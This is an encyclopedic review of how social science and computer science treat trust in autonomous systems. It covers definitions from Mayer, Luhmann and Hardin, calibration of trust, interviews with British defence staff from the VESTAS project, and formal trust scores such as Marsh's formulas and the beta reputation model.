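# Trust in autonomous systems: social-science accounts of trust and technical safety measures

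## What trust means in social science and in computer science

Psychologists, sociologists, philosophers and engineers all study trust in autonomous systems. An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions without step-by-step human instruction, such as a self-driving car, a warehouse robot, or a software agent that books flights for its user. Researchers study why people hand control to such systems or refuse to, and whether people's judgement matches how safe the systems are. The two may not match, because safety improvements don't always change how people feel about a system, and a company can change those feelings without changing how safe the system is.

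A passenger deciding whether to board a driverless shuttle can see an emergency-stop button and a certification sticker by the door. She cannot inspect the software, and once the doors close a bad driving decision could injure her. She might board because she has read the operator's accident record, because she is late for work, or because she saw eleven people get on and thought no more about it. Ridership figures would be the same in every case. Whether all of these count as trust depends on the definition, and researchers have offered many.

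### Definitions from the social sciences

Most later work on trust starts from a definition that Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) gave in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, a management paper about people who work together. They defined trust as one party's willingness to be vulnerable to another, in the expectation that the other will do something that matters to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor or control the other party. They thought earlier definitions lacked the element of vulnerability, which means that the truster must stand to lose something. They also distinguished being willing to take a risk from actually taking it, so a person can trust someone without ever having occasion to act on that trust.

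This definition distinguishes trust from cooperation and predictability. An employee may cooperate with a colleague she distrusts because a powerful manager would punish any betrayal, so she risks little and needs little trust. A boss who always punishes people for bringing him bad news is predictable, but they don't trust him with it.

In the same model, people consider a person trustworthy to the extent that they see ability, benevolence and integrity in him. Ability is skill in a particular domain, so a brilliant analyst may still be the wrong person to send to an important customer. Benevolence is wanting to do the truster good, apart from any profit in it. Integrity is holding to principles that the truster finds acceptable. A perceived lack of any of these can undermine trust. People also differ in their general propensity to trust, which matters most before they know anything about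 the other party. Ability is easy to apply to a shuttle, which can be judged on whether it brakes in time, but benevolence is a poor fit because a shuttle has no wants.

Rousseau and colleagues (1998), in *Not So Different After All*, reviewed how psychology, sociology, economics and organisational research use the word "trust". They defined it as a psychological state in which a person intends to accept vulnerability because she has positive expectations of another's intentions or behaviour. All these disciplines, they found, treat perceived risk and interdependence as conditions for trust. They also argued that trust is not itself a behaviour, such as cooperating, or a choice, such as taking a gamble, though it can cause or result from either. A full autonomous shuttle is therefore weak evidence that its passengers trust it.

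In a 1988 definition that Mayer and colleagues quote, the sociologist Diego Gambetta treats trust as a judgment of probability. To trust someone is to think it likely enough that he will do something helpful, or at least harmless, that we would consider cooperating with him. This definition adds degrees of trust and a threshold for cooperation, which can change with the stakes. A passenger might accept a one-in-a-hundred chance of arriving late but refuse a one-in-a-hundred-thousand chance of a crash. The definition also suits work that expresses trust as a number or a formula, as *Trust Management in the Internet of Everything* (Buhnova, 2022) does for networks in which devices score one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* places Gambetta's account among "risk-assessment views", which philosophers have criticized for not distinguishing trust from mere reliance.

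The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann was more interested in what trust does for people, which he argued is to reduce complexity. Nobody could act if they first had to find out everything that affects the outcome, so at some point people stop looking for information and act as though the other party will behave as expected. *Rethinking Trust in Responsible AI* (Tropmann-Frick, Gille and colleagues, 2025) summarises Luhmann's view as holding that this kind of trust must build on some past experience and is unnecessary when the outcome is already certain. Luhmann applied this account to institutions such as money, law and science as well as to people one knows.

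Luhmann also distinguished trust from confidence. People trust when they weigh alternatives and accept the chance of disappointment, and are only confident when no alternative occurs to them. Allegra Lab's *trust a pragmatics of social life* quotes his example of a man on a Sunday walk who does not expect a car to leave the street suddenly and hit him. The passenger trusts the shuttle on her first ride, but by the hundredth she may merely be confident in it, and a researcher who asked about her trust then would be asking about a decision she no longer makes.

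The political theorist Russell Hardin explained trust in terms of the trusted party's incentives. In his "encapsulated interest" account, a trustworthy person treats the truster's interests as part of his own because he wants the relationship to continue. The account fits a shuttle operator that would lose its riders and its licence after a crash, and it does not require the operator to be kind. But this motive protects only those interests whose neglect would end the relationship. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an employer who treats the women on his staff reasonably well because he enjoys fantasising about them. He behaves reliably, but the women would not call him trustworthy if they knew why. An operator that drives its passengers carefully but secretly sells their journey records would raise a similar doubt.

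In all these accounts the passenger has some grounds for trust, but the sociologist Guido Möllering argues that such grounds are never enough. *The Nature of Trust* (Möllering, 2001) draws on Georg Simmel, who wrote about trust at the start of the twentieth century. Möllering takes from him the claim that the link between a person's reasons and her trust is much weaker than researchers assume, and that a "further element", a kind of faith, has to make up the difference. Simmel regarded a farmer's belief that his crops will grow as weak inductive knowledge rather than proper trust.

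In *The Leap of Faith*, Möllering illustrates this with Debra Meyerson, Karl Weick and Roderick Kramer's study of temporary teams, whose main example is the film crew. Crew members may never have met, yet they depend on one another from the first day. They expect good work because everyone's reputation depends on the film. They can also rely on professional roles, and they gradually take greater risks as they see how the others perform. A colleague could still be incompetent or selfish, but they carry on as if that doubt had been resolved, which Möllering calls suspension. The idea is hard to test because suspension is the name for whatever the known reasons fail to explain, and he offers his own diagram of it as a simple heuristic. Engineers should still take it seriously because, if he is right, more evidence of safety reduces doubt but never eliminates it.

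These disagreements matter when someone tries to change the passenger's mind. On Gambetta's account, a credible accident rate should be enough. Luhmann would expect her not to read the rate, and would look for an institution she already trusts that has read it for her. Hardin would want her to know who loses money if the shuttle crashes.

### Trusting a machine, or only relying on it

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, adapted the concept to machines. They define trust as the attitude that an agent, which can be a piece of automation, will help a person achieve her goals when the situation is uncertain and she is vulnerable. Their review opens with examples of two opposite failures, for which they use the established terms misuse and disuse. In an example of misuse, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and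 the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In an example of disuse, operators at some paper mills rejected automated controllers and undermined their potential benefits.

They chose the word "attitude" deliberately. Following the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, they hold that beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is the attitude and reliance is the behaviour, so an operator can trust the automation, intend to use it and still not have time to switch it on. The willingness that Mayer and colleagues describe is close to an intention. The difference between this willingness and the attitude is usually slight, but a parent may think well of the shuttle and still be unwilling to put a six-year-old on it alone.

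Some philosophers and sociologists think it is a mistake to apply the concept of trust to machines. The philosopher Annette Baier observed that people can feel betrayed when their trust fails, but only disappointed when something they merely relied on fails. Someone who relies on an alarm clock, for example, is not betrayed when it breaks. *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* (Wacquez, Zibetti and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to social robotics. It describes trust between people as a mutual commitment that the trusted party could profit by breaking. The truster submits to the other's judgement, and each can make demands of the other. A robot meets none of these conditions, and it would be absurd to tell one, "Treat me the way I deserve to be treated!" The paper suggests that a sociologist could fairly accuse robotics researchers of a category error.

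The usual reply is that people make and run machines, and users can trust those people. Duenser and Douglas (2023), in *Who to Trust, How and Why*, describe a "duality of trust" in which a user relies on the technology and trusts its supplier. Tropmann-Frick and colleagues argue much the same from philosophy, holding that an AI system has no will and cannot betray anyone, but that its designers, developers and deployers can answer for what it does. For the shuttle, those answerable would also include the regulator that licensed it and the firm that services the brakes. Even Wacquez and colleagues grant that institutions build and deploy robots, that people may or may not trust those institutions, and that research on social robots has almost entirely ignored this.

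Wacquez and colleagues also offer a more psychological answer, pointing to studies in which people held robots to social norms and reacted to a breach much as they would to a person's. Mayer and colleagues had limited their definition of trust to a party whom the truster *perceives* to act with volition, so trust in a robot can fit the definition even if that perception is mistaken.

The objection seems right about blame, since a shuttle has no obligations to its passenger, and Duenser and Douglas warn that treating AI systems as morally responsible lets their developers avoid accountability. But it seems a weak reason to stop studying the passenger, because her willingness to rely on the shuttle is real, whatever one calls it. The objection does complicate measuring that willingness, because she may trust the vehicle and distrust the company, or the reverse, and a single question about "the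 shuttle" will not separate the two.

A safety mechanism is a technical feature that prevents or limits harm, such as the shuttle's emergency stop. If it works, it makes the passenger less vulnerable, whereas trust on most of these accounts means accepting vulnerability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, past a certain threshold, the more a person monitors and constrains someone, the less she trusts him. Mayer and colleagues likewise held that external controls allow cooperation without trust. An emergency stop could therefore lead more people to ride the shuttle because they have less to lose, even if they trust it no more than before.

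### "Trusted" in security, "trustworthy" in standards

In computer security, "trusted" means almost the opposite of what it means in everyday use. A trusted component is one whose failure can break the security policy, the rules for what the system must and must not allow. Calling a component trusted means that the system depends on it, not that it is reliable. If the shuttle obeys steering commands from a remote server, that server is trusted even if nobody has ever tested it. The shuttle's marketing department wants as many passengers as possible to trust it, but security engineers try to keep the number of trusted components small because the failure of any one could break the policy.

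Standards bodies mostly prefer the term "trustworthiness". ISO/IEC TS 5723, a 2022 international technical specification, defines it as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". Stakeholders are the people who use, operate or regulate a system and those it affects, so a self-driving car's stakeholders include nearby cyclists as well as its passengers. "Verifiable" means that somebody must be able to check that the system meets those expectations. In *Conceptualizing Trustworthiness and Trust in Communications*, Fettweis, Grünberg and colleagues (2024) discuss this definition alongside the view of the US standards institute NIST, which ties trustworthiness to assurance, meaning evidence and argument, often checked by a third party, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

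The ISO definition has the merit of not referring directly to anyone's feelings, though they still affect it through "expectations". Passengers who expect very little of a shuttle are easy to satisfy, and a cyclist may expect it to keep a distance that would make its passengers late. Fettweis and colleagues accept that the level of trustworthiness is always relative to some user's expectation. They list safety, robustness, privacy and transparency among its characteristics, and report that most of the characteristics have no generally accepted measure and that some conflict with others, as when tighter security makes a product harder to use.

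Their example of DES, an encryption method from the 1970s, shows how a system's trustworthiness can decline while the system stays the same. The number of calculations needed to find a DES key has hardly changed, but computers have improved so much that an attacker spending the same money can now find one in minutes instead of years.

A shuttle can be trusted in one sense but not in another, and one kind of trust can change without the others. Suppose nobody has audited the remote server. It is a trusted component because a fault in it could steer the shuttle into a wall, but it is not trustworthy by the ISO definition because nobody can verify that it does what people expect. The passengers, who have never heard of the server, trust the shuttle completely after a year of smooth rides. An auditor then finds the server sound, which gives some support to the claim that it is trustworthy. But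 when the local paper reports the audit, passengers who had never thought about remote steering begin to stay away. Finally, the engineers add an independent brake that overrides any command that would cause a collision, so the brake replaces the server as the trusted component for preventing collisions.

Trust is an attitude of the passenger, trustworthiness is a property of the shuttle and the organisation that runs it, and reliance is the passenger's use of the shuttle. She can rely on the shuttle without trusting it if no other bus serves her street, and she can trust it but travel by bicycle instead.

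Writers on AI often treat trust and trustworthiness as the same thing, although, as Buhnova writes, "trustworthiness does not guarantee trust." Duenser and Douglas reviewed 172 papers that discussed trust in connection with principles of AI ethics and found that many used the two terms interchangeably. In 108 of the papers the topic was transparency and explainability, and many assumed that explaining a system would build trust in it. Where the papers had evidence, it was unclear when explanations build trust.

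### Calibration and discrimination

If people's trust in a system can differ from its trustworthiness, more trust is not always an improvement. Lee and See use "calibration" for the match between a person's trust and a system's capabilities. Trust that exceeds those capabilities is overtrust, and trust that falls short of them is distrust, or undertrust. They use "resolution", which others call discrimination, for how much more people trust a better system than a worse one.

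An invented example shows why both are needed. Shuttle A completes 90 of every 100 trips without help from a remote operator, and shuttle B completes 70. Three riders who know both shuttles estimate how many of 100 trips each will complete without help.

| | Shuttle A | Shuttle B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual performance | 90 | 70 | 80 |
| Ana expects | 90 | 70 | 80 |
| Ben expects | 80 | 80 | 80 |
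| Carla expects | 70 | 50 | 60 |

Ana's trust is well calibrated, and she tells the shuttles apart. Ben's trust is right on average, but he undertrusts A and overtrusts B, and he shows no discrimination between them. Carla undertrusts both by 20 trips but sees the full difference between them, so she would choose between them as well as Ana would.

Now suppose the operator runs an advertising campaign that raises every figure by ten points. Carla's errors shrink from 20 to 10, but Ana, who had been exactly right, now overtrusts both shuttles. Ben becomes right about A but overtrusts B by 20. The operator may well report the ten-point rise in average trust as a success. A message telling riders which shuttle needs more help could have corrected Ben without misleading Ana, and might not have changed the average.

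The example measures trust and performance on the same scale, which real questionnaires rarely do. No failure rate corresponds to "I mostly trust it", so calibration is hard to establish from ratings. Discrimination is easier to establish, because a researcher only needs to know which system is better and see whether people trust it more. The example also assumes that we know which kind of performance matters. A shuttle that stops and calls for help at every puddle would complete few trips but might seldom hurt anyone. A rider who correctly expects few completed trips could still be badly calibrated about danger.

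Lee and See add that trust varies in functional specificity. A person whose trust is highly specific distinguishes between a system's functions and modes, so she might trust the shuttle's lane-keeping but doubt its handling of roadworks. With low specificity, even an honest, attentive user can overtrust a system, because she has watched it do one thing well and assumes that it does the rest equally well.

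### Ratings, behaviour and interviews

The easiest way to measure trust is to ask people to rate it. The Human-Computer Trust Scale has nine statements about a system's competence and benevolence, the risk people see in it, and the legal or physical protections around it. Respondents mark their agreement from one to five, and the mean is their trust score. In *How Much Trust is Enough?*, Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026) studied what these scores mean. They gave the scale to 711 people who had watched a video about police facial recognition and to 227 who had watched one about paying by face. They also asked them to choose one of seven phrases, from "I completely do not trust it" to "I trust it completely". People who chose neighbouring phrases did not always have reliably different scores, so the researchers had to merge the seven phrases into four.

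Beltrão and colleagues argue that a moderate-to-high trust score is healthier than the highest possible one, and that complete trust may be a sign of overtrust. This is a sensible caution, but their respondents judged the technology from a few minutes of video and the surveys did not measure how well it works, so the scores cannot show that anyone trusted it too much. The scale measures a disposition before use, and Beltrão and colleagues acknowledge that it is uncertain how far this carries over into behaviour. They also warn against comparing scores from different studies, because the setting and the material people see affect their answers.

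Researchers can instead observe whether people board a vehicle, whether they leave the system in charge, and how soon they take over. This behaviour is closer to what matters for safety, and it can be compared with what the system was doing at the time. But behaviour has many causes besides trust, as Rousseau and colleagues' definition implies. Lee and See include workload and operators' confidence in their own skill among the factors that change reliance when trust does not change. Mayer and colleagues also cite an older argument that a study of trust needs meaningful stakes and a truster who knows about them, which is a problem for laboratory studies. A volunteer in a driving simulator cannot be hurt, so she may take her hands off the wheel only because she knows it is a simulator, and not because she trusts the system.

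Interviews can reveal reasons that the other methods miss, as well as whom people have in mind when they talk about trust. Defence staff, for example, have described three different kinds of trust to interviewers. Interviews can also challenge the theory behind a questionnaire. *Trust in the face of uncertainty*, an interview study of trust between people, argues that trust is an alternative to thinking in terms of risk, a separate way of dealing with uncertainty. If so, a survey that measures trust by asking people to estimate risks is measuring the wrong thing.

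Interviews usually involve few people, who explain their actions afterwards to a stranger, so they cannot show how common a view is or whether the speaker would act on it. Interviews are also poor at finding what Luhmann called confidence, because a passenger who rides an autonomous shuttle regularly and has stopped thinking about it has little to report until the interviewer's question makes her think about it again.

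## Interviews with defence staff about the systems they use

VESTAS (Verifiably Safe and Trusted Human-AI Systems) was a British research project about how people come to trust autonomous systems and what they know about the engineering that keeps those systems safe. It was part of the £33 million Trustworthy Autonomous Systems programme. Researchers from the University of Southampton, the University of Nottingham and King's College London coordinated the programme.

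In *Verifiably Safe and Trusted Human-AI Systems*, Akintunde, Young and colleagues (2023) proposed applying formal methods, but starting from what users themselves understand by trust. Formal methods check mathematically whether a model of a system has a stated property. Engineers might prove, for example, that a drone never leaves its permitted area, while the soldiers beneath it worry whether it can tell them from the enemy. They called the approach sociotechnical, meaning that researchers study people, organisations and machines as one system.

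The University of Southampton describes three phases of work. The researchers would first identify the stakeholders and their concerns about safety and trust, then find out how much each group knew about possible technical solutions, and finally look for ways of talking about those solutions that would make more people aware of them. The last two phases deal with safety awareness, which means knowing that a safety mechanism or assurance exists and, more fully, knowing what it does and where it stops working. Raising awareness is worthwhile only if it improves people's trust or judgement.

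Akintunde and colleagues also claimed that researchers seldom combine the social science of trust with the computer science of safety. One of them, Salehi Fathabadi, later made the claim more strongly in *The Trust-Safety Divide*, which describes two "research universes" that "rarely intersect". Its argument rests on examples and opinion surveys, not on a count of publications. Researchers may seldom combine the two fields, but there are exceptions. The 2023 agenda itself cites Koglbauer and colleagues, who reported in 2018 that adapting automatic emergency brakes to snowy roads improved drivers' trust in them.

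### Ten interviews

The project's main evidence about people comes from *Trust equals less death* by Salehi Fathabadi and Leonard (2024). They worked with an unnamed defence and security organisation, where a research director helped them find interviewees. Over a year they held ten online interviews of about an hour each, knowing that some subjects would be off limits for national security reasons.

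The interviewees included a 23-year Air Force veteran who had moved into software safety and regulation, and two Army majors, one with combat experience in Afghanistan and the other a helicopter pilot and instructor. They also included an Army reservist, a designer of autonomous submarines, two analysts who study how people and machines work together, an engineer who studies how people use equipment, an adviser on gun systems, and the head of innovation for counter-terrorism policing. Most of them now design, test or study systems, and few would have to rely on one in combat.

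Salehi Fathabadi and Leonard's first three research questions were how people define trust, what trust in an autonomous system means during operations, and how much people trust such systems now. The other three were how well people understand the technical solutions that keep a system trustworthy, how that knowledge affects their trust, and what obstacles remain. The researchers sorted the answers by question, then looked for recurring themes in the answers to the first three. They drew on these themes and existing theory to build a typology of three kinds of trust. They acknowledge that they chose to emphasise these categories and that the typology is illustrative and incomplete.

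### Absolute, interactional and self-based trust

Absolute trust is complete and unquestioned. The submarine designer said, "Trust is the ability to be hands off." Such trust can come from the chain of command, as the Air Force veteran explained: "I trust something because I'm told to."

Interactional trust is conditional and changes with experience. The helicopter pilot described "an initial base level" of trust that later dealings with a person or group raise or lower. Salehi Fathabadi and Leonard compare this to keeping a hand on the gearstick, because the person has handed over control but is ready to take it back.

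Self-based trust depends on a person's own skill and control. The major who had served in Afghanistan described trust as "me knowing" that the system works. The police innovation head wanted to check a system's constraints himself, and thought it was often a mistake to take systems at face value.

The researchers' "levels" differ in how much control a person is prepared to give up, and are not really amounts of trust. Mayer and colleagues' definition of trust requires a willingness to be vulnerable. Self-based trust may hardly count as trust in the system under that definition, because a pilot who expects to rescue the aircraft herself is mainly trusting her own ability. She might still leave the autopilot on for most of the flight, and an observer who recorded only that could not distinguish her from a colleague with absolute trust.

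According to Salehi Fathabadi and Leonard, the kind of trust people described varied with their rank and role. Less senior staff, mostly in the land forces, leaned towards absolute trust because the services train them to follow orders without question. Pilots and others who make their own decisions leaned towards self-based trust. People in technical, security and intelligence posts tended to take the interactional position and keep evaluating the system as they worked with it.

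The link between kinds of trust and rank or service is plausible, but the quotations in the paper fit it only loosely. The same Army major appears under all three kinds of trust. The remarks that illustrate absolute trust come from him, the veteran, the submarine designer, the reservist and one of the analysts, none of whom is clearly a junior soldier. Only one interviewee had served in the Air Force, and his remarks appear under absolute and interactional trust, not under the self-based trust that the researchers associate with that service. The researchers acknowledge that some people shifted position. With only ten interviewees, the link with rank is a hypothesis for a larger study. The shifting may be the more useful observation, since a questionnaire that gives each person a single trust score would not record it.

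Interviews with 14 US Air Force pilots, reported in *The Complex Relationship of AI Ethics and Trust in Human–AI Teaming*, give some support to what they say about pilots. The pilots saw themselves as something like parents to a machine teammate that was still developing. They would feel responsible for its behaviour and might not lose trust in it over an early unethical act. They would judge a mature teammate more harshly, and would want to understand its processing before trusting it again. The British major was less patient with machines. If a fellow commander repeatedly failed to turn up at a rendezvous, he would make contingency plans, but he found it easier to discard a vehicle that let him down.

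One of the British analysts gave a reason for keeping control that better safety evidence would not address. She said many aircrew want to fly the plane and drop the bombs themselves, and that if systems did it all for them, they might as well take a better-paid job in industry.

### When trust costs lives

The paper's title comes from the major, who told the interviewers, "Trust equals less death. It's as simple as that." In defence work a moment's hesitation can kill someone, so there is an obvious case for equipment that people will use without stopping to question it.

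But the system may be wrong. The same analyst imagined one that reported "a load of bad guys" on a bus that turned out to be a school bus. A crew that trusted the report would have killed children whom a more hesitant crew might have spared. She raised the case to explain why trust would be hard to rebuild afterwards, but it also shows why calibration matters more than the amount of trust. Salehi Fathabadi and Leonard call absolute trust an unworkable goal, and say that highly trained people in dangerous jobs need to use their own judgement.

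Even experts can find it difficult not to treat a machine as if it had intuition. An analyst who works with underwater vehicles admitted to treating them like sheepdogs, with some basic intuition about what to do. The analyst, a software engineer, knew how the vehicles were programmed and that they had no such intuition. But the instinct to treat them this way came back whenever a vehicle went into the water, and the analyst had to keep correcting for it.

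### What staff said about understanding the systems

Most of the interviewees the paper quotes on the subject thought people who understand a system are better placed to trust it. The engineer who studies how people use equipment gave the most practical reason: someone with a technical background can see what the system is doing and why, and so knows when to intervene. The helicopter pilot wanted to know where the gaps in his own understanding were, how a system signals failure, and whether its performance declines gradually or collapses. A crew that gets several minutes' warning can rely on an autopilot that would be dangerous if it failed suddenly.

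Understanding also affects how people react to surprises. The pilot said he loses trust when something unexpected happens and he cannot work out why, because he does not know whether it will happen again. The analyst with the underwater vehicles said that trust grows when a vehicle repeats the same behaviour in the same conditions, and falls with even slight variations. This is bound to be a problem for autonomous systems, since much of their value lies in adjusting to circumstances. A submarine that always took the same route would be no use if something were blocking that route. The Air Force veteran said that users should stop expecting to predict exactly what a system will do and trust it to achieve the outcome, and that they should be able to find out why when it fails.

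Training had not kept up with the equipment. The gun-systems adviser said that his colleagues had added automation to a system to help its users but had not trained them enough. The major said that soldiers can generally operate new autonomous systems but understand little about how they work, and that learning a system's limits takes large field exercises.

Many operators also struggle with how engineers express those limits. The veteran said that a lot of them "don't understand probabilities" or graphs. Suppose a drone's display gives a 70 per cent chance that a vehicle is hostile. If the figure is accurate, about three in ten such vehicles are not hostile, and an operator who takes 70 per cent to mean "yes" will attack them too.

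Salehi Fathabadi and Leonard propose visualisation and "public engagement", although the "public" is mainly defence staff. Engagement could range from telling staff about decisions to letting them help decide. Pictures and simple indicators would replace some of the numbers, so that people without technical training could follow what a system is doing and say what they need from it. Salehi Fathabadi and Leonard also recommend real-time feedback on the system's actions and the reasons for them. The police innovation head had asked for something similar, an explanation in the users' own language of what the system is trying to do, what constrains it and how it may have failed.

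The proposal responds to real complaints, but the researchers did not test it. The veteran said better indicators were something his colleagues were still looking to build on. Simplifying a display means leaving something out. A green light would be easier to read than "70 per cent", but worse for the three vehicles in ten that the system gets wrong. The researchers write mostly of visualisation "enhancing" trust and confidence, and a designer who took that as the aim could achieve it with a display that hid the system's weaknesses.

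For *Adoption Barriers of Unmanned Aerial Systems in the Armed Forces*, Navickienė (2026) interviewed six Lithuanians with experience of operating military drones. Their trust depended partly on knowing that the drone has a built-in procedure for lost communications, which should bring it back safely for reuse. The British submarine designer had wanted the same confidence that "the kit will come back", whether or not it completed the mission. This is safety awareness of a particular mechanism, and it's much easier to teach than a general understanding of drones. At the fuller level, an operator would also know when the procedure might fail, for instance if jamming blocked satellite navigation as well as the radio link.

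### Whether knowledge really changes trust

Salehi Fathabadi and Leonard conclude that technical understanding can significantly affect trust, and that explaining systems better would increase it. Their interviews cannot establish this, because they record only what ten people believe about the effect of knowledge on trust. The researchers did not measure anyone's trust before and after an explanation, and had no comparison group of similar people who were not given one. Navickienė's interviews have the same limitation.

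The interviewees could be honest and still mistaken. A soldier who already trusts a system may use it more, and so learn more about it. People who know a lot about a system often also have more control over it, and the control, rather than the knowledge, may make them comfortable. Several of the interviewees also study or explain systems for a living, so they unsurprisingly think explanation matters.

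The gun-systems adviser said that "the more you know how a system works, the more confidence and trust" you will have, and he meant confidence in yourself as well as in the system. The two kinds of confidence can have opposite effects on whether someone uses the system. A pilot who learns how the autopilot works might trust it more and still switch it off more often, because she now feels able to do better.

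The evidence is even weaker on formal verification, the subject that the VESTAS researchers most wanted to connect with trust. Salehi Fathabadi and Leonard write that knowledge of mathematical verification can boost users' confidence, but none of the three remarks they quote in support mentions it. The reservist comes closest elsewhere, when she describes a system that had passed "multiple verification and validation stages", gave explainable feedback and let the user override it. It is unclear which of these three features reassured her, or whether she would have cared if the verification had involved a proof or only a long series of tests.

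The sheepdog example also complicates the conclusion. That analyst had more technical knowledge than most operators will ever get from a visualisation, but still had to resist expecting too much of the vehicle. This is only one person's account, but it suggests that someone can know a system's limits and not act on that knowledge. The engineer who praised technical understanding similarly said that when you are tired and overloaded, "it's just quite nice to go with it".

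A proper test would teach a randomly chosen half of the operators what a drone does when it loses its signal. All the operators would then fly missions on which the drone sometimes failed. If the trained half took over more often than the untrained half when the drone was failing, and less often when it was working, the lesson would have improved their judgement. If they took over less often whether or not the drone was failing, the lesson would only have increased their reliance on it.

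*Black Box Warfare*, whose abstract Schneier (2026) quotes in *AI for Military Support*, addresses a related question through experiments. It tested a replica of an AI system that recommends military targets in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. It found strong evidence of aversion to the algorithm, especially when a strike threatened high collateral damage, contrary to a widespread fear that people defer too readily to machines. Adding features that explained the recommendations reduced the aversion and, according to the abstract, led people to evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully.

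This is better evidence than an interview would give that explanations can change how soldiers respond to a machine. But it concerns the reasons for a particular recommendation, not knowledge of a safety mechanism, and less aversion is an improvement only if the recommendations are good. Soldiers may also behave differently in the field. One of Schneier's readers quotes a passage from the same paper about Lavender, a targeting system used in Gaza, which mentions reports that many operators approved its suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. The reports attribute this to strong trust in the system, but it could equally have been pressure from above, and timing the approvals would not show which was the cause.

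Interviews can reveal influences on trust that experimenters might not think to test. Few would think to vary whether aircrew feel that a machine is taking the best part of their job. They would also be unlikely to ask about satnavs, though one of the analysts finds that people whose satnavs have failed them expect military systems to fail them too. Interviewees can also draw on years of work in which mistakes killed people, which no ethical experiment could reproduce.

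*Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, by Short, Cady and colleagues, describes US Army work that gathered both qualitative and quantitative measures of trust from the same group of more than 80 soldiers, in settings ranging from table-top exercises to simulations and mock combat.

### Trust among people who cannot step in

Defence staff are unusual in having some control over the systems they discuss. *Trust in AI-assisted Decision Making* (Vereschak, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) includes interviews with people who had much less. The French-led team spoke to seven practitioners who develop or manage AI systems and seven "decision subjects", people about whom someone had used AI to help make a decision. Five of the decision subjects had applied for jobs, one for a loan and one for access to services. Two researchers coded the transcripts independently and then compared their codes, a check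 that Salehi Fathabadi and Leonard do not report.

Vereschak and colleagues found that other people influenced trust in AI more than the features of the system did. One practitioner said that clients who help design a system trust it before it exists, because they already trust the team. Another said that current users tend to trust an AI system when they hear that most other users found it helpful. One job applicant linked trust in the system to trust in those who use it, and thought employers should at least tell applicants about the system. Interviewees generally thought certification could increase trust, but five of the seven decision subjects said it mattered who issued the certificate.

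The researchers ranked people above features based on their interpretation of 14 conversations, and their questions may have encouraged this ranking. They asked practitioners how they establish the trust "of various stakeholders", which makes an answer about relationships more likely. They also recruited partly through friends and colleagues, and four of the seven decision subjects were engineers or software developers, so the group is not typical of people who apply for jobs and loans.

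The defence interviews also suggest that trust in a system depends partly on trust in the people and organisations behind it. A soldier who trusts equipment because a superior told him to is trusting the superior, and the Lithuanian drone operators cared who had manufactured the drone. *Workshop Report* (McGarry, 2021), which summarises a discussion among 22 experts for the same British programme, calls trust a "distributed concern", spread over the relationships between users, companies, regulators and others. Explaining how a system works may therefore do little to reassure someone who doubts the organisation that runs it.

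The two groups of interviewees disagreed more clearly about explanations. Most of the defence staff wanted more of them. The practitioners were divided, and one pointed out that people use planes and cars without knowing how they work. Decision subjects found explanations complicated and doubted that they helped. One remarked that anyone with the time to check the explanations would have made the decision without the AI system.

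The difference makes sense if knowledge is useful mainly to people who can act on it. A pilot who learns that the autopilot performs badly in icing can take the controls when ice forms, but a job applicant who learns that the software marks down gaps in employment cannot undo the gap or the rejection. The decision subjects wanted a way to influence the result, and the loan applicant wanted "to negotiate" with the system and point out what it had missed. A clear route of appeal would probably help them more than a better diagram.

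## Trust written as a formula

The defence staff and job applicants could say in their own words why they trusted a system or didn't, but software that has to rely on other machines needs a notion of trust that it can compute. Suppose a supermarket's dispatch program has a crate of groceries to send out. It can delegate the job to one of six autonomous delivery vehicles that belong to different firms, or keep the crate. Computer scientists have written hundreds of trust models to help with such choices in multi-agent systems, which are collections of programs, machines and people acting in a shared setting.

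### Scores from experience

An early model came from Marsh (1994), in *Formalising Trust as a Computational Concept*, a doctoral thesis whose formulas a programmer could build into an artificial agent. He explains the model informally in eCampusOntario's *And so, to Calculations*, a textbook chapter. An agent has a basic inclination to trust, a general level of trust in each party it knows, and a situational trust in that party for a particular task. Marsh trusts his brother, for example, but not to fly a plane. He calculates situational trust as follows:

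situational trust = utility × importance × general trust

Utility is what the agent stands to gain, and importance is how much it wants the task done. The estimate of general trust comes from past dealings, which a fair-minded agent might average and an optimist might judge by the best one alone. The agent cooperates if its situational trust exceeds a threshold:

cooperation threshold = (perceived risk ÷ perceived competence) × importance

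Suppose the dispatcher puts utility at 0.8, importance at 0.5 and its general trust in a vehicle at 0.75. Its situational trust is then 0.30. If it estimates the risk at 0.4 and the vehicle's competence at 0.8, the threshold is 0.25, which is below its situational trust, so it hands over the crate. If roadworks raise the risk to 0.5, the threshold rises to about 0.31 and it keeps the crate.

The formulas have some odd consequences. Importance multiplies both sides of the comparison, so it cancels out and never affects the decision. A bigger reward also raises the dispatcher's "trust" in a vehicle, even when the dispatcher has learned nothing new about it. The reward may be a good reason to take a chance on the vehicle, but it isn't evidence that the vehicle is trustworthy.

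Marsh later added regret and forgiveness. After a betrayal, the agent's loss of trust depends partly on how much each side regrets what happened, and an unforgiving agent waits longer before it starts to rebuild trust. The regret formula has symbols for what the agent lost, what it meant and how it felt, but the calculation uses the cooperation threshold and the importance of the relationship instead. Marsh presents this as "the start of a conversation about how trust might look" and invites readers to substitute their own formulas.

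Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, started from statistics instead. They wanted to help strangers trade online, where going to court often costs more than the goods are worth. In its simplest form their model needs only a count of good and bad outcomes:

trust = (successes + 1) ÷ (successes + failures + 2)

The result is the expected success rate, assuming every rate was equally likely before anyone had seen the vehicle work. A vehicle with no record therefore scores 0.5. A vehicle with 8 successes and 2 failures scores 9/12, or 0.75, and one more failure lowers its score to 9/13, or about 0.69.

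A vehicle with 2 successes and no failures also scores 0.75, but on much less evidence, and a single failure would lower its score to 0.6. The full probability curve behind the score would show the difference, since the curve is wider for the newer vehicle. *Formal Trust Model for Multiagent Systems* keeps this information by measuring certainty separately, based on the evidence.

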